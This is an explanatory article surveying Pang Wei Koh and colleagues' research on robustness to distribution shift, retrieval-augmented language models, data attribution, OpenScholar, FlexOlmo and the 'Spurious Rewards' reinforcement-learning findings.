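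This is probably because many species share a concept such as black wings, so the concept appears against many backgrounds in training and the background is less useful for predicting it. In *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) trained a bottleneck model on the same data and also got an error of 48.2%.

An error of nearly half is still very high, and Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment. They don't expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust. If most knees with bone spurs had been X-rayed on one machine, for example, the bone-spur score could depend on the machine.

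### Training for the worst group

A developer who already knows which background is misleading can train against it without any concepts. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, did this with group DRO, which picks

the θ that minimizes the largest of L₁(θ), …, Lₘ(θ)

where L₁ to Lₘ are the average training losses on the m groups. The algorithm gives each group a weight, repeatedly raises the weights of groups with high losses, and updates the parameters using the weighted loss. It needs a group label for every training example, but not for the examples it meets in use.

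Koh and his colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset, which has two classes, waterbirds and landbirds, usually shown on matching backgrounds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training examples are waterbirds on land. A model that misclassified only those 56 would still have a training accuracy of 98.8%.

Group DRO can fail with a large neural network, which can fit its training data perfectly, including the 56 atypical birds. The average and worst-group losses are then both close to zero, so group DRO has almost nothing left to improve. The network may have memorized the rare examples, which won't help it classify new ones. This happened on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces in which few blond people are men. Standard training and group DRO both had near-perfect training accuracy in every group, but a worst-group test accuracy of 41.1%.

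Sagawa and colleagues therefore kept the networks from fitting the data perfectly, either with a strong penalty on large parameters or by stopping training early. A network trained this way must make some errors, and the objective affects which examples it gets wrong.

| Worst-group test accuracy | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings, full training | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
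| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Best settings found for each method | 63.7% | 91.4% | 47.8% | 88.9% |

Group DRO's gain over ERM depends heavily on how ERM is trained. With early stopping, group DRO beats ERM by 79 points on Waterbirds, but early stopping made ERM far worse. The gain is 26 points against ERM with the usual settings. Sagawa and colleagues also tried a much simpler method, showing the model equal numbers of examples from each group. It reached 88.0% on Waterbirds, only 3.4 points below the best group DRO result. It did much worse than group DRO on a third task, judging whether one sentence contradicts another, where it got 64.8% and group DRO got 77.7%.

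### WILDS and shifts in real data

The shifts in Waterbirds and TravelingBirds are artificial. For *WILDS* (2020), Koh, Sagawa and colleagues worked with specialists in several fields to assemble ten datasets with more realistic shifts. Each dataset had to show a large drop in performance, split training and test data in a way that matched a real use, and have enough variety in the training data that a better method might reduce the drop. Some datasets test a model on places or sources missing from the training data, some on whichever group from the training data it handles worst, and some on both.

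In Camelyon17, models look for tumors in tissue samples. Models trained with standard methods were 93.2% accurate on new samples from the training hospitals and 70.3% accurate on samples from another hospital. In iWildCam, models identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras. Their score, which weights all species equally, was 47.0 for cameras from the training data and 31.0 for new ones.

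Part of such a gap could arise because the new data are harder. Densely planted wheat, for instance, is difficult to count even for a model trained on it. Where they had enough data, Koh and colleagues checked this by adding some examples from the new setting to the training data, and performance in that setting improved. Selection also partly explains the size of the gaps. Koh and colleagues left out several real shifts that caused no appreciable drop, including one between product categories in Amazon reviews, so WILDS can't show how often a change of setting lowers performance.

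Training methods designed for robustness mostly didn't help. On Camelyon17, standard training was more accurate than group DRO (68.4%) and two methods that encourage a model to use features in the same way across hospitals (59.5% and 64.2%). Group DRO prepares a model for a new mix of familiar groups, but an unfamiliar hospital isn't a mix of the old ones. The exception was CivilComments, where models detect toxic comments and the groups are comments that mention particular identities, such as Muslim or female. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy there from 56.0% to 70.0%, still well below the standard model's average of 92.2%.

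Later papers by Koh and his collaborators tried other approaches. WILDS 2.0 (2021) added unlabeled data to eight of the ten datasets, since a new hospital usually has plenty of images before it has labels. Methods that used this data had only limited success. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), whose first author is John Miller, found that models with higher accuracy on familiar data usually had higher accuracy on shifted data too, and that the relationship was nearly linear. General improvements in models should therefore help under many shifts, even if a gap in accuracy remains. But the relationship was weaker on Camelyon17, so a hospital can't rely on it.

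Targeted augmentations had more success. In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023), Irena Gao, Sagawa, Koh and others altered the training images to vary the misleading features while keeping the useful ones. The background of a wildlife photo can mislead a model, but it also shows the habitat, which helps identify the animal. They therefore pasted animals only onto backgrounds from places where the species might live. The approach beat the previous best results on three real-world datasets by 3.2 to 15.2 points, but it requires someone to know which features are misleading.

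### Reweighting examples by influence

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, which is expensive. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (Qiao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which Koh co-authored, presents a method that needs group labels only for a much smaller validation set. The method first trains a whole network in the standard way on most of the training data. It then freezes everything except the last layer and retrains that layer on the remaining training examples, each with its own weight. Influence functions estimate how changing each example's weight would affect the loss on every group in half of the validation set. The method raises the weights of examples that would help the groups with high losses, retrains the layer and repeats. The other half is for choosing the final model.

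Influence estimates are often unreliable for deep networks, but here they only have to describe the last layer. With a penalty on large parameters, that layer's loss is strictly convex, as the formula requires, and its Hessian is small enough to invert. Leaving out the Hessian lowered average worst-group accuracy over four datasets from 82.5% to 79.4%.

Group DRO averaged 82.0% on the same datasets, so the new method's main advantage is that it needs fewer group labels, not that it is more accurate. The new method scored higher on Waterbirds (92.9% against 91.4%) and lower on CelebA (87.0% against 88.9%). The comparison also includes more recent scores for CivilComments, a WILDS dataset. Qiao and colleagues got 71.7%, and sampling the groups equally got 72.0%, a difference well within the variation between training runs. Both are only about two points above group DRO's 70.0% in the original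 WILDS paper. These scores are for training methods, and today's largest language models might do better.

The method also worked well despite random labeling errors. When Qiao and colleagues assigned wrong class labels to up to 40% of the held-back examples, worst-group accuracy fell only slightly, because nearly all the mislabeled examples from small groups received weights close to zero. They didn't test it against an attacker who coordinates the errors. The method also lowers average accuracy, and because it retrains only the last layer, it can't add anything that the rest of the network failed to learn.

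## From training data to sources: the work on language models

The methods described so far change what a model learns from its training data or explain what it learned. In 2024, Koh became an early-career fellow of AI2050, a program of Schmidt Sciences. His current project for the fellowship aims instead to make language models rely less on their "often-inscrutable" parameters and more on documents they can look up. If asked a medical question, such a model would first find relevant papers in credible journals, then combine their information into an answer that cites them.

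### How retrieval works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An ordinary model gets its facts only from its parameters. A retrieval-augmented language model also looks up documents in a collection, called a datastore, and uses them when it answers.

Before any questions arrive, the developers cut the datastore into short passages. A smaller model, the retriever, turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. If a doctor then asks whether patients with a certain kidney disease can take a certain painkiller, the retriever turns the question into a list of numbers too and picks the passages whose lists are closest. The system puts those passages in front of the question, and the language model continues from the combined text. An ordinary model computes its answer y from the question x alone, as y = f(x),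 while this one also uses the retrieved text z, as y = f(x, z).

Asai, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval*, argued that models of this kind should replace ordinary ones. Koh is the fourth of the seven authors. They list five weaknesses of keeping all knowledge in the parameters: the models get facts wrong, especially obscure ones; readers can't easily check the answers; developers can't easily remove a document whose owner objects; new information requires more training; and the models have to be very large. A datastore helps with all five. The doctor can read the retrieved passages, for example, and a hospital can replace an outdated guideline without retraining the model.

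Asai and colleagues also explain why retrieval had so far helped mainly with factual questions. Retrievers select text that resembles the question, but the most useful text for a reasoning problem may not resemble it. Most language models had also been trained without retrieved passages, so irrelevant passages can make their answers worse, and the answers sometimes include claims that the passages don't support. Searching a large datastore also takes a lot of computation. The unsupported claims are the most troublesome problem for the medical case, because a doctor may trust an answer more when it has a citation.

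### The trillion-token datastore

Most datastores at the time held a few billion tokens, often just Wikipedia. For *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (Shao, He and colleagues, 2024), the team built one of 1.4 trillion tokens, mostly web pages, with books, scientific papers and code as well. Koh is the last author, a place that in computer science usually goes to a supervising researcher. The system gave the language model three passages per question. These are the scores of Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model from Meta:

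| Test | No retrieval | Wikipedia only | Full datastore |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 64.1 | 72.6 | 77.0 |
| Natural Questions (search queries) | 26.6 | 34.6 | 34.6 |
| MMLU (many academic subjects) | 45.8 | 48.3 | 49.3 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 36.6 | 38.5 | 39.4 |

On the first two tests, the small model with retrieval beat a model nearly twice its size without retrieval. On the medical exams, which are closest to the AI2050 example, the gain was under three points. A datastore of books alone did slightly better (39.8). Shao and colleagues suspect that these exams need more reasoning than recall, and that the datastore had too few medical papers and textbooks. Weaker models stayed near chance on MMLU and MedQA even with retrieval.

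The choice of passages also limited performance. When Shao and colleagues retrieved 500 passages and used the correct answer to pick the best three, scores on the factual tests rose well above those of any realistic method. The datastore evidently contained useful text that the retriever had ranked too low. Koh's group has kept working on this problem, including in *ReasonIR* (2025), which trains retrievers for reasoning tasks.

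Rulin Shao, Sewon Min, Luke Zettlemoyer and Koh presented a forerunner of the study, *Retrieval-based Language Models Using a Multi-domain Datastore*, at a 2023 workshop on distribution shifts. It seems to be a separate study rather than a draft of the later one, since the 2024 paper apparently cites it for findings about a different kind of retrieval. The choice of workshop is good evidence that the four researchers connected retrieval with Koh's earlier work on distribution shifts. Asai and colleagues also make this connection, listing adaptation to new data distributions among the advantages of a datastore.

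### Three meanings of attribution

Koh and others also discuss retrieved text alongside the tracing of training data. *Data-Centric AI in the Age of Large Language Models* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) treats data attribution and the information a model receives during use as parts of one research program. Both can produce a document to show the user, but a document from the training data may mean something quite different from one the model received during use.

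Take a sentence that OLMo, Ai2's open language model, produced about a Seattle landmark: "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair". A user who asks where this came from could want any of three documents:

- **A cause.** This is a training document without which the model would have been less likely to write the sentence. Influence functions try to find documents of this kind.
- **A match.** This is a document that contains the same words.
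- **Support.** This is a source that gives good reason to believe the sentence, whether or not the model ever trained on it.

A single page could be where the model learned the date, contain the model's exact sentence, and confirm the date, but these could also be three different pages. The model might have learned the date from an encyclopedia article that worded it differently. A list of popular myths might contain the exact sentence but label it false. A city archive might confirm the date without having been in the training data.

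Researchers' tests can also confuse the examples that cause a model's output with those that support it. *TRAK* (2023), which presents a method for causal attribution, defines "fact tracing" as finding the training examples that cause a model to state a fact. But the benchmark it uses checks whether a method finds examples that express the same fact, which is closer to support.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of a model's training data in a few seconds for text that matches the model's answer. It is fast because the developers sorted the text in advance, roughly as a dictionary sorts words, so the tool can look up a phrase without scanning everything. For each position in an answer, the tool finds the longest stretch that appears word for word in the training data. It keeps the stretches that are long or contain unusual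 words, fetches up to ten documents for each, and shows the ones most relevant to the whole conversation first.

Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it. They suggest using the tool for fact-checking, but the user has to open the page and judge whether it is reliable. They cite Koh and Liang's influence functions as the classical approach but say they take too much computation for trillions of tokens. They look for matching text instead, assuming it is likely to be influential. The paper's speed and relevance tests don't check that assumption.

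Exact matching also misses many copies whose wording has changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. It did well on very short snippets, but on those longer than 15 tokens it was much worse than a rival method at ranking the true source first, because every new name breaks the match. Fiction raises a similar problem. *CopyBench* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2024), with Koh as last author, measured how often models reproduce copyrighted novels. Literal copying rose from 0.2% in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to 10.5% in the 70-billion-parameter version, and copying of events and characters rose from 2.3% to 5.9%. A search for identical wording would miss much of the copying of events and characters.

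### OpenScholar

OpenScholar looks for sources that support its answers. It is the closest of these systems to the AI2050 plan, although it serves scientists instead of doctors. Researchers at the University of Washington and Ai2 released it in 2024 and published it in *Nature* in February 2026. Akari Asai led the work, Hannaneh Hajishirzi was the senior author, and Koh is one of more than two dozen authors.

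Asai (2024), in *Scientific literature synthesis with retrieval-augmented language models*, describes a datastore of more than 45 million papers, split into about 250 million passages. A retriever finds candidate passages, and a second model, the reranker, sorts them more carefully. A language model with 8 billion parameters then drafts an answer with citations, criticizes the draft, retrieves more papers where citations are missing, and revises. The team trained this model on examples from the same process of drafting and revision. The rest of the system also works with other language models, such as GPT-4o.

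On its own, GPT-4o made up 78% to 90% of its research citations, according to the University of Washington, while OpenScholar cited sources as accurately as human experts. Much of the difference in invented citations comes from OpenScholar's design, since it cites papers it has just retrieved and is therefore unlikely to invent them. It is harder to ensure that a real paper supports the sentence that cites it. Asai measured this with citation F1, a score that falls when statements lack support or citations are irrelevant. On computer science questions, adding OpenScholar's retrieval and feedback to GPT-4o raised the score from 0.1 to 39.5 out of 100, but a lot of the support was still weak or missing.

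Sixteen scientists also compared the systems' answers with answers written by experts. They preferred the small OpenScholar model's answers to the experts' 51% of the time, the GPT-4o version's 70% of the time, and plain GPT-4o's 32% of the time. But the OpenScholar answers were longer. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026) reports that the two versions averaged 1,447 and 706 words, against 424 for the human answers, and that the study attributes their success mainly to breadth and depth. Readers may well want breadth and depth, but the comparison doesn't show which answers the scientists would have preferred at equal length, or whose claims were more often true.

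Asai lists several other limits. OpenScholar may cite a paper that merely mentions a method instead of the one that introduced it. It may retrieve outdated work or make statements that no citation supports. It also sometimes cites papers from memory, and these may not exist. The *Nature* study found no invented citations in computer science or biomedicine, so this problem may now be rare. The datastore contains only open-access papers, a serious gap in fields where most research is behind a paywall. The researchers say that such systems can't fully automate literature reviews, according to Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026). The comparison was with GPT-4o, now an old model, so it doesn't show how OpenScholar would do against the best models of late 2026.

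The team has moved on to a successor, DR Tulu, which searches in several steps and writes longer reports, according to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026). Koh is the last author of the DR Tulu paper (2025).

### Withdrawing data from a trained model

Deleting a paper from a datastore stops the model from retrieving it, but doesn't change what the model learned in training. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) built a language model that lets data owners withdraw their training data too. Koh is one of 23 authors, and the paper acknowledges AI2050's support for him.

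The design starts from a model with 7 billion parameters, trained only on public text. Each data owner takes a copy and duplicates the feedforward network in every layer. The owner trains the duplicates, called experts, on private data and keeps everything else frozen. Because all the owners train alongside the same frozen public model, their experts work together later without joint training. In a smaller test, the average score fell from 46.7 to 38.8 when experts were not trained alongside the public model.

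The developers then combine the experts into one model. A router scores how well each expert suits each token, and only the few with the highest scores run. The router has a separate row of numbers for each expert, so the developers can delete an owner's expert and its row to remove that owner's data from the model without retraining.

Shi and colleagues tried this with seven datasets, including news, code, mathematics and Reddit posts. They report an average relative improvement of 41% over the public model, but the average scores in their full results rise by only 24%, from 42.4 to 52.4. The largest gains are in mathematics (8.2 to 48.5) and code (1.1 to 17.2). In the smaller test, FlexOlmo, which keeps the data separate, scored 47.8, below the 51.5 of a model trained on all the data together, though that model used about twice the computing power. When they removed the news expert, FlexOlmo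 got worse at writing news and stayed about the same at unrelated tasks.

FlexOlmo comes close to showing directly how a model would behave without certain data, which influence functions only estimate. This comparison is an interpretation, since Shi and colleagues present FlexOlmo as a form of model merging. It also holds only for whole datasets, because an owner who wants to withdraw one document would have to retrain the expert.

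The guarantee has gaps in practice. If a newspaper withdraws its expert but copies of its articles are in the public data, the model has still learned from them. An optional last step tunes the router on public documents chosen because they resemble the private ones, which could leave a faint trace of a dataset after its expert is gone. Most of the "closed" datasets were stand-ins assembled from public sources, so the experiments didn't test the method with an actual hospital or publisher.

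Sharing an expert can also reveal some of the data it was trained on. Shi and colleagues gave models the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 mathematical documents and sampled ten continuations per document. FlexOlmo reproduced 0.7% of the documents almost word for word, compared with 1.6% for a model trained on the mathematics data alone and 0.1% for one trained without it. For sensitive data, which would include hospital records, the team recommends differentially private training, which mathematically limits how much a model can reveal about any one example.

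### Rewards that carry no information

Koh's group also studies how to tell what a language model is good at. *EvalTree* (2025), by Zhiyuan Zeng, Yizhong Wang, Hajishirzi and Koh, organizes the capabilities tested by a benchmark into a tree to show where a model is weak. This approach can be read as similar to the search for a worst group.

A rising score can be misleading too. Developers often improve a model's mathematics by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper with 14 authors including Koh, replaced the correct rewards with useless ones. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and tested it on MATH-500, a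 standard set of problems. Correct rewards raised its accuracy by 29.1 percentage points. Rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4 points, rewarding incorrect answers by 24.1, and rewarding the right format by 13.8.

The effect depended on the model. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in their survey, *Checking the Checkers*, that Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and that even Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

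*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains to clipping, a rule in the training algorithm that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20% either way and a token has a probability of 0.9. The upper limit never holds it back, because a 20% rise would take it above 1, but the lower limit stops it from falling below 0.72. Random rewards push the probability up and down equally often, so these uneven limits make the token more likely on balance. Training therefore strengthens whatever the model already tends to do, and Qwen tends to reason in the style of computer code, which helps with mathematics. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the team later reported that a meaningless prompt raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt, which supports the idea that the ability was there before the training.

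Others suspect that the model had seen the test problems in training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) supports this by showing that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could fill in the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave lasting gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers of the network that seem to switch it from reasoning to recall.

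Memorization probably explains much of the effect on MATH-500, but perhaps not all of it. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) points out that a model can be strong at a task without having seen the test, and suggests that the effect depends on this strength. Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, also argue that useless rewards can help without contamination.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the cause is still an open question. But the studies agree that a model's existing habits can matter more than the reward, and that a benchmark older than the model can make almost any reward look useful. WILDS similarly showed that a method can succeed in one setting and fail in another, though this parallel is also an interpretation. Gupta and Joshi recommend testing new training methods on several model families, against random rewards, and on problems published after the model's training data.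 Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen.
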